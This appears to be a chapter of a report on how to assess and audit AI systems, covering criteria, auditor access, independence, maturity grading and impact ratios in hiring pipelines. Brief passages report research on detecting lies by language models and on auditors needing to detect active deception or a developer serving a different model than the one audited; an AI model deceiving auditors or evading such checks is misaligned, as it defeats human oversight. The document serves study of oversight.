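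Two honest assessors could disagree about whether a hospital has met the aim "The alert should help patients." They could instead check a criterion such as "Each month, a nurse and a physician meet at the bedside within 30 minutes of at least 90% of alerts" by counting the meetings. The hospital would still have to justify the two numbers and add criteria for the rest of the aim, such as the deteriorations that the software misses.

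Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) call this kind of assessment a criterion audit in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. An independent external auditor checks an AI system against a public list of conditions, all of which it must meet to comply with a particular law or standard. The auditor must be able to verify each condition and reach an unambiguous answer.

They wrote 14 criteria for New York City's hiring law, in three groups. The table gives one from each.

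| Group | Criterion | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal results | The company defines which outcomes are good for a candidate | Why it chose that definition, for example interviews rather than job offers |
| Governance | The company defines the duties of whoever is accountable for unequal results | That this person or committee can influence changes to the product |
| Risk assessment | The company has evaluated the tool's bias risks | That it considered the risks from the viewpoint of several affected groups |

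The law explicitly requires only the first kind of analysis. Lam and colleagues added the other two because they doubt that an auditor can trust the figures without knowing how the company produced them. Their example is hiring software that spreads candidates over several pages, so that recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. If the risk assessment mentions this, the auditor checking the impact ratios should ask whether they were calculated with this in mind.

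In the procedure Lam and colleagues propose, the company submits its own tests and documents, and the auditor checks whether they are true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues prefer this because auditors may be less critical of tests they ran themselves, but they accept that direct testing by the auditor may guard better against rubber-stamping. All of them work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, and they do not measure whether the method finds more problems than other methods.

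### How an audit can meet a standard and miss its purpose

Vague criteria can defeat the purpose of an audit even when everyone complies with them. Forensic laboratories in the United States use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse mixtures of DNA from crime scenes. The software calculates how strongly the evidence supports one explanation over another, for example that the mixture contains the suspect's DNA rather than a stranger's. An analyst supplies some of the inputs, including an estimate of how many people contributed DNA. Each laboratory has to run its own tests of the software before using it in criminal cases, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for those tests.

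*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard with five test reports on one program, STRmix, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. All five reports could count as compliant but fell short of the standard's own goals.

| Goal of the standard | Its wording | What laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software together with its users | Tests shall include "evaluating user input parameters" | Two gave the software the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate |
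| Judge results against expectations set in advance | Tests shall "address" accuracy and similar measures | One reported false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software performed "as expected", without having stated an expectation |
| Test enough samples | Laboratories shall perform "sufficient" studies | One tested the consistency of repeated runs on a single mixture, another on eight |
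| Restrict use where the software fails | No explicit requirement | None ruled out any type of DNA sample |

The analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to a mixture can greatly affect the software's results. In one New York City report, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several false negatives came from such mixtures. A laboratory that gives the software the true number will not see these errors. Judges may nevertheless treat compliance as a sign of quality, and in one federal case the court counted it in favour of admitting the software's results.

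The study shows what the standard allows, but not how often laboratories do what it allows. Where the wording was ambiguous, Jin and colleagues chose the most permissive reading, and an accreditation body might be stricter. Only the Maryland report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others are older than the standard. The public repository held five reports, although STRmix's developers say that 91 US laboratories use the software. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software.

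Jin and colleagues recommend that each requirement specify who must act, the minimum they must do and any step that must come first. A better requirement might read, "The laboratory shall list the types of sample it intends to analyse, set a maximum error rate for each, and exclude any type that exceeds it." The laboratory would still choose its own limits, but it would have to set one for each type of sample.

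### Whether to automate at all

A precise criterion can also measure success at the wrong task. The US healthcare model that estimated illness from past costs was good at predicting costs. According to *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), a closer measure of medical need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

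Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit should ask who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. It should also ask who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can challenge its decisions. They would add this "power test" to existing assessments of systems that strongly affect people's lives, such as those used in welfare, policing and hiring.

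One objection is that these are questions for legislatures. Whether a welfare office should automate its fraud checks, for example, is a political decision, and assessors are not elected to make it. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not set policy, but they argue that choosing an AI system's objective is already a policy choice, and that treating it as a technical detail protects it from scrutiny. They want the audit to make the choice visible and identify who is responsible for it.

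If a criterion concerns how an organisation decided to buy an AI tool, an assessor can check whether someone with the authority to decide compared the tool with at least one option that doesn't use AI, and what evidence they used. Because an organisation could invent a justification afterwards, the assessor should ask for documents from before the purchase. If there are none, the assessor can report this and leave the decision about the tool to the organisation or the legislature.

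### What each kind of access can support

An assessor can query a system, inspect its internal workings, or examine the documents, staff and operational records around it. The table shows what each kind of access would contribute to an assessment of the hospital alert.

| Access | What the assessor does | Claims it can support | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries ("black-box" access) | Enters patients' measurements and reads the scores | How the score responds to different patients | Why the vendor designed it that way, and what staff do with it |
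| Internal workings ("white-box" access) | Reads the formula and the weight of each measurement | Which measurements drive the score | Whether the hospital runs the same version, and what staff do with it |
| Documents, staff and records | Reads test reports and alert logs, and interviews nurses | Who chose the threshold, and what happened after past alerts | How the model would score types of patient it has not yet met |

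*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Queries do not expose the company's code, and the auditor can repeat the same test after the company retrains the model. Auditors can also use queries before launch to test cases that have not yet arisen. However, queries cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and *Addressing the regulatory gap* both argue that queries alone are not enough. This is compatible with the first paper's position, which describes a minimum.

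The auditor should decide in advance what to presume when the evidence is weak. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares this to the burden of proof in court. If the auditor presumes that a hiring tool is fair, the company benefits from allowing only a few queries, because a small sample will rarely prove otherwise. Requiring the company to prove that the tool is fair gives it a reason to provide more data.

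Goyal and colleagues used simulations to measure how far more data or computing power can make up for limited access. The gap between two groups can range from 0 to 1. When the auditor had enough computing power, more queries reduced the error in estimating this gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing more of the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. For swapped answers, an auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made.

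Goyal and colleagues also tested how well an auditor could detect lies by language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal layers averaged 0.90. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, it averaged 0.92.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies more access made them worse. The simulated auditors also learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors seldom have. The exact figures may not carry over to real audits, but the results support matching an auditor's access to the claim being tested. For instance, an assessor comparing the hospital alert's error rates between ethnic groups should ask for more patient records before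 asking for the source code.

### Checking a model without seeing it

When a company refuses access, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can sometimes help. It lets one party convince another that a statement about a calculation is true without revealing anything else.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) describes how a bank could use a cryptographic proof to show that its credit scores come from an approved model. The bank first gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, which would no longer match if anyone changed the model. It then runs the model on approved data and generates a proof. The auditor checks the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the model.

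Such a proof can replace direct access when the claim is about a specific calculation. For example, it would prevent a developer from secretly answering an auditor's query with the result for a different input. But the bank could still use a different model for its customers, a risk that Scaramuzza and colleagues compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software behaved differently during tests than on the road. Ruling this out requires separate checks on the running service. A proof also cannot replace interviews and records, because it cannot show whether the approved model was a sensible choice or whether loan officers follow its scores.

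Computing time is another limit. For a very simple model, proving one result took about 0.6 seconds, while calculating it took about five millionths of a second. The largest model that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested had 3.5 million parameters, far fewer than a modern large language model. A company can save time by proving only a sample of its results. It can also run the model in a protected area of a computer chip. In earlier studies, this took at most about twice as long as ordinary processing, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker.

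### Auditing frontier AI companies

Access is especially contentious at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should assess such a company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. The company may run internal models with wider permissions and fewer safeguards, change a filter the day after the audit, or protect its public service well while leaving the model files easy to steal.

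The paper proposes four levels of assurance, each of which requires more access than the one below.

| Level | Typical duration | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information and interviews with key staff |
| 2. Moderate | Months or more | Partial access to internal workings, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, and staff across several departments |
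| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any concern |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Enough knowledge of all systems, hardware and governance to detect active deception |

The lower two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. In January 2026, the paper recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, the top two levels were not yet feasible. The external investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model, so in that respect they had less access than level 1 calls for.

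The proposed levels are useful because they show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust. But the paper has no evidence yet on how many more problems audits at the higher levels would find. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain business if companies adopted the levels.

### Who hires, pays and dismisses the assessor

Even an assessor with clear criteria and full access may be lenient with a paying client. Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the organisation it audits, or if strict safeguards control the conflict of interest when that organisation pays. They warn that little currently stops AI auditors from making their audits easy to pass. Clients can look for the most lenient auditor, a practice known in finance as opinion shopping, and an auditor with stricter rules may lose business.

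Sometimes it is unclear who did the validation. The Colorado genotyping report opens with a memo stating that ESR, the developer of STRmix, had submitted the summary and data files for the laboratory's audit. ASB 018 says that the laboratory "shall validate" the system but does not specify which parts the laboratory must do itself.

Companies also pay their financial auditors, and the accounting profession has dealt with this conflict of interest for much longer than AI auditors have. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a committee of independent directors at each US listed company, rather than its managers, to appoint the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. The act also bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it created a board to inspect audit firms.

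These rules have not removed the conflict. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard to show what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. The Wirecard scandal came to light in 2020, long after the US reforms, although Wirecard was a German company under different rules. The paper also describes an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less.

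For AI, the paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. It also recommends new ways of paying auditors and standard contract terms to make opinion shopping harder. Lam and colleagues mention government selection of auditors and legal liability for false assurance. The EU's Digital Services Act already prevents an auditor from serving the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

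A hospital could adopt some of these safeguards without a new law. Its board could choose the assessor, because the manager who bought the alert should not. The board could also agree the fee in advance and require written reasons for any dismissal.

Independence can conflict with access. Goyal and colleagues contrast evaluators inside an AI company, who see a great deal, with outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. One solution, which *Frontier AI Auditing* includes in its second level, is for an outsider to repeat a sample of the insiders' tests.

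The contract should also settle what the assessor will publish. Lam and colleagues want the public report to state the overall result, the auditor's opinion and whether the system met each criterion. They would let the company review a draft, but only to correct factual errors and important omissions. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts a redacted public version if the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, receives the full report.

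### Terms to put in writing

The assessor should have the following terms in writing before starting work. The last column lists signs that the engagement may be too constrained to support its conclusion.

| Term | What the contract should state | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The conditions, thresholds and evidence required | The organisation can choose the measure after seeing the results |
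| Scope | The versions, settings, sites and staff to examine, and what the assessment leaves out | The assessor cannot follow up an unexpected problem |
| Access | The queries, records, documents and interviews the assessor will have, and for how long | The organisation picks every record and interviewee |
| Changes | Notice of any update, and which updates cancel the conclusion | The vendor can change the system during the assessment without telling anyone |
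| Payment | A fee that does not depend on the result, and a list of other work for the client | The assessor hopes to sell the client a solution to the problems it finds |
| Dismissal | Who can end the contract, and for what reasons | The manager responsible for the system can end it at will |
| Publication | Who will receive the full report and what the public will see | The organisation can remove findings or block the report |

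An assessor who cannot get adequate terms can refuse the work or limit the conclusion. Financial auditors can issue a disclaimer of opinion, in which they state that they are giving no opinion and explain why. If a hospital lets an assessor query the alert but withholds the ward records, the assessor can report how the score responds to different patients but should decline to say whether the alert protects them.

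## Assessing the organisation that builds and runs the system

Once the contract is in place, the assessor can assess the people who chose, built and run the system. Kim and colleagues have published a step-by-step procedure for this that an outside assessor can follow. It covers one AI system from the first idea to daily use, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 audit covers an organisation's management of AI in general.

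### Interviews and artefacts

The assessor first puts a name to each of six roles. In the imaginary hospital with a deterioration alert, they might be:

| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Sets goals and policy | The medical director who approved the purchase |
| Designer | Turns the need into a technical task and plans how people will use the tool | The physician who chose the threshold and ward procedure |
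| Developer | Prepares data and trains the model | A data scientist at the vendor |
| Deployer | Tests the tool on site and fits it into existing work | The manager of the hospital's record software |
| End-user | Acts on the output | A ward nurse |
| Affected community | Lives with the consequences | Patients, relatives and a patients' group |

One person can have several roles. In the procedure's first trials, some interviewees had been designer, developer and deployer at once.

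The assessor then interviews these people about each stage of the system's life, from deciding its purpose, through data, modelling and testing, to deployment and monitoring. A chart of roles against stages helps the assessor decide which stages to ask each person more about. A nurse, for example, can say little about how the vendor trained the model but a lot about what happens after an alert.

The assessor asks nearly everyone some of the same questions, such as what they were responsible for and who should have made the key decisions. Comparing the answers can expose a gap. If the physician thinks the software manager checks for missed alerts, and the manager thinks the physician does, probably nobody does. Other questions depend on the person's role. The assessor asks leaders which alternatives to AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down, and end-users how they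 get from the system's output to a decision.

The assessor also collects artefacts, including the data, source code, models, test results and documents. The assessor uses the interviews to grade the process and the artefacts to grade the outcomes. For instance, the physician may say in an interview that she compared several thresholds, and the test report would show what she found.

### Grading one row

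A maturity matrix is a table that describes poor, adequate and good practice for each part of a job. Kim and colleagues wrote one with 41 rows. The assessor grades each row twice, once for process and once for outcome, as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading.

One row concerns how well the system fits existing work. In plain words, its grades are:

| Grade | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
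| Lagging | The team never looked at how people do the job now or where the tool would fit | The old way of working is better in every relevant respect |
| Basic | The team looked at the current work, but only in part, and may not have agreement to change it | The tool follows some good practice but disrupts the work and fits poorly |
| Intermediate | The team has agreement, but could have consulted more people or documents | The tool requires major changes but fits on the whole |
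| Industry-Leading | The team understands the work and has agreement | The tool fits |

The grades for process and outcome can differ. A team might consult every ward and still produce an alert that interrupts nurses while they give out medicines, or consult nobody and produce a good alert by luck. Kim and colleagues grade both because neither is enough on its own, but they don't claim that a good process causes a good outcome.

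The assessor also uses the matrix to make recommendations. If a team is rated Basic, the assessor recommends the steps described under Intermediate and checks on the next visit whether the team has taken them.

### The overall opinion

The assessor gives an opinion on each of five groups of stages, based on the worst grade in that group. The worst of those five opinions becomes the opinion on the whole system. In effect, a single grade out of 82 can decide the result:

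| Worst result anywhere in the matrix | Overall opinion |
|---|---|
| A row that the assessor could not grade for lack of access | Inadequate access to perform the evaluation |
| Lagging | Does not meet baseline expectations |
| Basic | Meets baseline expectations, but without evidence of best practice |
| Intermediate or better | Meets best practice |

Suppose the imaginary hospital gets Intermediate for all but three of its grades. The alert fits poorly into the nurses' work, so the outcome grade there is Basic. The hospital has also never considered what to do if the alert harms patients, and has no way to switch it off, so both the process and outcome grades on that row are Lagging.

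| Stages | Worst grade | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and problem | Basic | Meets baseline |
| Data | Intermediate | Meets best practice |
| Modelling | Intermediate | Meets best practice |
| Testing | Intermediate | Meets best practice |
| Deployment and monitoring | Lagging | Does not meet baseline |

The overall opinion is therefore that the hospital does not meet baseline expectations. Averaging the grades on a scale of 1 to 4 would have given the hospital 2.94, almost exactly Intermediate, and hidden the missing off switch.

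If the vendor also refuses to show its training data, the overall opinion changes to "inadequate access", which may look less embarrassing than a failure. An organisation that expects a bad result could exploit this by withholding one document. Readers should therefore also check the stage opinions and individual grades, which the report template includes.

The published rules need clarifying and correcting before anyone relies on them. A stage fails if a row's rating "(for both process and output)" is Lagging, which could mean that one Lagging grade is enough or that both grades must be Lagging. The hospital fails on either reading, but a hospital with a sound written plan and no working switch would fail only if one Lagging grade is enough. The rows on consulting stakeholders in the purpose and testing stages also contain a drafting error. As worded, a team that used none of the input it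 received would get the top outcome grade. The assessor should settle such points with the organisation before grading starts.

### What two pilots found

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already withdrawn. The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four employees for the first system and seven people, including three end-users, for the second. Each interview lasted one to two hours.

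The idea for the document tool had come from senior leaders. One leader described the business's "aggressiveness" in wanting to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The team did not consult the intended users properly at the start and ended up, in the designer's words, "building something that no one was asking for". Users responded badly to the tool in testing, and it was never put into use. In the housing project, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people later in the process but had no way to find out.

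These are serious problems, and a test of either model's accuracy would have missed them. But a competent interviewer might have found them without a standard procedure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one-off assessments could raise similar issues, and that their own findings match earlier research. In their view, the advantage of a standard procedure is that it makes assessments consistent and comparable across organisations, but two pilots can't demonstrate this.

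The researchers also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, from financial services, car manufacturing and a non-profit organisation. The experts mostly found the procedure complete and easy to learn. One found it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three wanted changes for companies that buy their models, such as an extra role for the people who integrate them. These opinions are weak evidence of usability because the experts had seen a short presentation but had not graded anything themselves, and because the researchers recruited them through their own professional contacts and referrals.

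The pilots have larger gaps:

- The researchers collected no data, model results or documents, so they did not test the half of the matrix that depends on artefacts. Under a strict reading of their own rule, both systems would probably have received the "inadequate access" opinion. They do not publish the grades.
- They interviewed nobody from the affected communities. One housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all.
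- The first pilot helped them write the matrix, so it could not also be an independent test of it.
- Neither organisation tried the recommendations under observation, so nobody knows whether they would have improved anything.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of this and claim no causal effect. They say a proper test would randomly assign organisations to use the procedure and follow them for years. NIST and PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, helped fund the work.

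### Whether a public agency is ready

Some tools are technically promising but go to an institution that can't yet use them. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose a way to check this before a public agency expands an AI project. They cover five areas:

| Area | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Who can approve or stop the rollout, and does the tool suit front-line work? |
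| Data | Can the agency collect and share representative data on the scale it needs? |
| Human oversight | Are there enough qualified staff to check the results and act on them? |
| Money | Who will pay for maintenance and retraining after the pilot? |
| Regulation | Has the agency settled consent, data sharing and complaints? |

The team decides whether the agency is ready for internal validation, a limited pilot, broader deployment or none of these yet, and does not give it a score. A gap can block the project, limit its size or only need watching. For example, the project may have to stop if there is no legal basis for sharing the data, while a shortage of trained operators might only restrict it to a pilot.

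Legara and colleagues drew the five areas from two projects in a large national school system. In one, software estimates young children's body measurements from photographs so that staff can refer those who may need help. The team had data and an early model within two months. Extending data collection to other schools took more than six further months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each site and work around the school calendar.

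The other project analyses recordings of children reading and speaking for signs of learning difficulties. The team started with a different project but abandoned it because the necessary data did not exist. Before wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigmatising labels, and a formal route to qualified help.

Kim and colleagues judge how well people have designed, built and run a system, whereas Legara and colleagues judge whether the institution receiving it can cope with it at a particular scale. Kim and colleagues' matrix includes maintenance costs and the fit with existing work, but a hospital could still buy an alert with excellent grades for data and modelling and have too few physicians at night to respond to it. Under Legara and colleagues' readiness check, the hospital might run the alert only during the day until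 it had hired more physicians.

Because the framework has no fixed thresholds, a team can allow for local conditions, but two teams could also reach different decisions from the same facts, and nobody has tested whether they would. The five areas explain the two school projects well, which is expected because they were drawn from those projects. All three researchers work at the Philippine education department, and they say they could not recommend the framework for general use until independent teams have tried it in other sectors and countries.

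### Lost memories and rehearsed answers

Interviews depend on people who remember what happened and are willing to describe it. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one interviewee's memory of the early stages felt "a little messy". Kim and colleagues recommend assessing a system early, while the original staff are still there and mistakes are easier to fix. This is sensible but untested, since both their pilots assessed work already done. An early assessment also can't cover how the system performs in use, so others would have to follow.

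Health care has more experience of interviewees who prepare for an assessor. *The survey visit as a key evaluative event in accreditation* (Due, Thorsen and Kousgaard, 2021) studied 11 Danish general practices before and after accreditation visits. Most staff tried to comply and to describe their work honestly. But five practices misrepresented something, usually their compliance with a rule they thought excessive. One claimed to clean every day when it did not, partly because the doctor had heard that colleagues would say the same. A nurse took off her rings a couple of days before the visit to avoid questions about them.

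Most assessors also asked fewer questions about areas that a practice had documented well. Good paperwork could reduce scrutiny in AI assurance too, especially now that an organisation can produce polished documents with little effort.

The Danish assessors used several techniques to get past prepared answers. They asked staff to describe a patient's whole route through the practice (a "tracer question"), and they asked about each task in the room where it was done. One assessor opened some cupboards and found emergency medicine stored in disorder, although the practice's documents had suggested otherwise. At the hospital, an assessor could pick three past alerts at random and ask the nurses on duty what they did. Due and colleagues report that assessors found such questions useful, but they did not compare them with ordinary questions.

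Surveys of hospital management offer other safeguards. For *Measuring management practices in primary health care facilities*, a study in Nigeria, interviewers questioned the person in charge and also a randomly chosen health worker, out of colleagues' hearing. *A validated survey to measure Chinese hospital management practices* describes telephone interviews in which managers did not know the questions in advance and interviewers did not know which hospital they had called. Someone assessing an AI system could easily choose staff at random, but could hardly avoid knowing whose system it was. The questions would not be secret either, because Kim and colleagues have published theirs.

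The best evidence on surprise visits is discouraging. Ehlers, Simonsen and Jensen (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, randomly assigned Danish hospitals to announced or unannounced visits and found no difference in how well they met performance indicators. Australia has nevertheless required short-notice assessments of hospitals since July 2023. Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, list the tricks that such visits are meant to prevent, such as putting the most compliant staff on duty. They found little evidence so far that short notice works, and they have yet to report results from their own study of two Queensland hospitals.

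### Assessors who disagree

Kim and colleagues did not test whether two assessors would give the same system the same grades, and some of their experts expected inconsistency. Results from other fields suggest that assessors' grades would usually be close but often differ by one level.

Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors’ assessments reliable?*, asked 286 English hospital inspectors to rate the same ten short descriptions of services on a four-level scale. For one description, 93% chose "good", but for another, 51% chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good". When the researchers simulated groups of five inspectors deciding by majority vote, agreement rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

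The inspectors had more trouble deciding which category a piece of evidence belonged to, such as safety or leadership. Individual agreement on that was only 0.34. A matrix with 41 rows is prone to the same problem. Its rows on risks and on wider impacts are so similar that Kim and colleagues had to add a note explaining the difference.

Agreement between assessors also depends on the evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors graded 30 instances of AI security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical grades in 60% of cases and were within one level in 97%. They differed mostly where there was a written description but nothing concrete to inspect. Assessors may therefore also disagree on the process half of the matrix, which relies on interviews.

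Small disagreements over individual grades can have a large effect on the overall result. *AgentStripes* (2026) describes a maturity model for AI agents. When both the panel and the evidence file changed, grades matched in 84% of the cells that both panels had rated, but the overall level matched in only 11 of 22 cases. When only the panel changed, the overall level matched in all eight cases. Eight cases is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that assessors should agree on what evidence to collect as well as how to grade it.

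The worst-grade rule is especially sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a system deserves Intermediate in all 82 grades, and the assessor wrongly gives Basic 2% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁸², or about 81%, so the system would usually miss the "best practice" opinion it deserved. Boyd and colleagues recommend combining ratings so that one or two doubtful ones can't change the overall result, but that would again risk averaging away a fatal weakness.

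The rule also treats all rows as equally important. A hospital that has documented none of its early decisions gets the same overall opinion as one that can't switch off a harmful alert. One solution would be to decide in advance which rows are critical, much as Legara and colleagues separate gaps that block a project from gaps that only need watching. Two assessors could then grade the critical rows separately before comparing their grades, as the Nigerian interviewers did with their scores. Neither AI framework has been tested this way.

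According to Boyd and colleagues, clear definitions and training should help inspectors agree too, but experience alone may not, since more experienced inspectors sometimes disagreed more. Consistency also affects whether people cooperate. Participants interviewed for *Stakeholder perspectives on implementing accreditation programs* said that managers and front-line staff lose interest in accreditation when assessors seem to judge by different standards.

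### Why organisations seldom volunteer

One expert, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance. Internal teams know the business and the system better, and an outside assessment takes time and money and may produce a damaging report.

Kim and colleagues and their interviewees suggest reducing the work involved by concentrating on high-risk systems, starting early, asking people fewer questions about stages they hardly know, and perhaps replacing some interviews with emails. Emails would save time but make answers easier to rehearse. Some experts thought companies would be more willing to use a version written for their industry. Kim and colleagues also raise the possibility of publishing reports regularly, so that customers and investors can put pressure on organisations that do badly. They have not tested any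 of these ideas.

Organisations may be more willing to be assessed if the assessment meets a need of theirs. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that audits could let AI companies prove they are obeying the law, and could protect a company that behaved responsibly from excessive blame after an accident. This depends on there being a law to obey, and the paper notes that companies comply unevenly with voluntary commitments.

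Denmark made accreditation mandatory for almost all general practices and paid each practice 20,000 kroner per doctor, half in advance and half once it was accredited. Of the 1,606 practices that completed the process, 1,596 gained accreditation. The requirement and the payments got practices to take part, but the second payment also gave them a financial reason to hide their faults.

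## Measuring outcomes along the whole decision chain

An organisation can score well on its procedures and still produce unequal results. To check for this, an assessor must count what happens to people along the decision chain, which is the ordered series of human and automated steps from a person's entry into a process to the final outcome. Two calculations show how a count at one step, or a single total for the whole chain, can mislead.

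### Small gaps that multiply

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply to an employer that selects in four stages. At each stage, 50% of the remaining men and 45% of the remaining women go through. Every stage then has an impact ratio of 0.9, well above the 0.80 benchmark.

| Stage | Men left | Women left | Ratio at this stage | Ratio since applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software screening | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
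| Test | 2,500 | 2,025 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Interview | 1,250 | 911 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Offer | 625 | 410 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

An auditor who examined any single stage would find nothing wrong, but a woman who applies has only two-thirds of a man's chance of an offer. Multiplying the ratios of women's to men's pass rates at each stage gives the overall ratio exactly, as long as each rate counts only the people who reached that stage and men remain the reference group throughout.

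*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows that auditors can find equal treatment of qualified people at every stage of a process that treats them unequally overall. This can happen because the first stage often looks for something different from the last. Suppose 100 men and 100 women could all do a job well, but only 80 of the men and 50 of the women have good résumés, because fewer women had help writing them. The employer interviews everyone with a good résumé and hires half of each group, 40 men and 25 women. Each stage treats the people it considers qualified equally, but over the whole process women who could do the job are hired at 0.63 times the rate of men who could.

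A later stage can't always correct unfairness in an earlier one. Bower and colleagues point out that if the first stage lets through only one or two members of a minority, the employer could hire all of them and still fall short of a fair total.

### Equal totals that hide unequal parts

In the second calculation, an agency considers 1,000 men and 1,000 women for two kinds of job.

| Jobs | Men considered | Men shortlisted | Women considered | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
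|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better paid | 800 | 80 (10%) | 400 | 30 (7.5%) | 0.75 |
| Lower paid | 200 | 40 (20%) | 600 | 90 (15%) | 0.75 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse than men in both kinds of job, but the totals are equal because the agency considers most of the women for lower-paid jobs, where everyone has a better chance. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

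Disparities at different stages can also offset each other. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam as the first step towards promotion. The pass rate was 54% for Black candidates and 80% for white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted 11 of the 26 Black candidates who had passed and 35 of the 206 white candidates who had passed. Over the whole process, 22.9% of Black candidates and 13.5% of white candidates were promoted.

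The agency argued that this total was a complete defence. The court disagreed by five votes to four, because the law protects each employee's chance to compete, and the Black employees who failed the exam gained nothing from other people's promotions. The agency could still use the usual defence that the exam tested skills the job needed.

Under the federal enforcement guidelines published by the EEOC (2024), agencies usually won't examine the separate stages of a decision process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. An employee could therefore sue over a stage that the agencies would leave alone. An assessor who reports results for both the whole process and each stage gives readers the figures for either approach.

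### The chain in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, runs a service that finds candidates for employers' vacancies. Gemma Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* (August 2026) audits the service using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so a person considered for 30 jobs appears 30 times.

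The agency's analysts search for candidates on a proprietary platform from TalentClue. The decision chain has seven stages, and information was missing at every one.

| Stage | What happens | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends in its requirements | Any documented check of those requirements for bias |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes charge of the vacancy | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
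| 3. Search terms | The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords | The keywords |
| 4. Search | The platform matches and ranks candidates | The filters used, and the platform's matching rules |
| 5. Results | The platform returns a list of profiles | The candidates it left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst picks from the list | The reasons for each choice |
| 7. Hiring | The employer interviews and decides | Systematic records of the outcome |

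The gap at stage 5 makes it impossible to calculate an impact ratio for the search itself. If 50 men and 100 women were eligible and the platform returned 40 of each, it returned 80% of the men and 40% of the women. The impact ratio would be 0.5, even though the list looks balanced.

### What the records showed

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of hires, a difference that was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell does not give an impact ratio for this, but it follows from the shares:

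Impact ratio for women = (49.8 ÷ 51.5) ÷ (50.2 ÷ 48.5) = 0.93

The picture changes at the shortlisting stage, once the records are split by type of job or by age.

| Group of records | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
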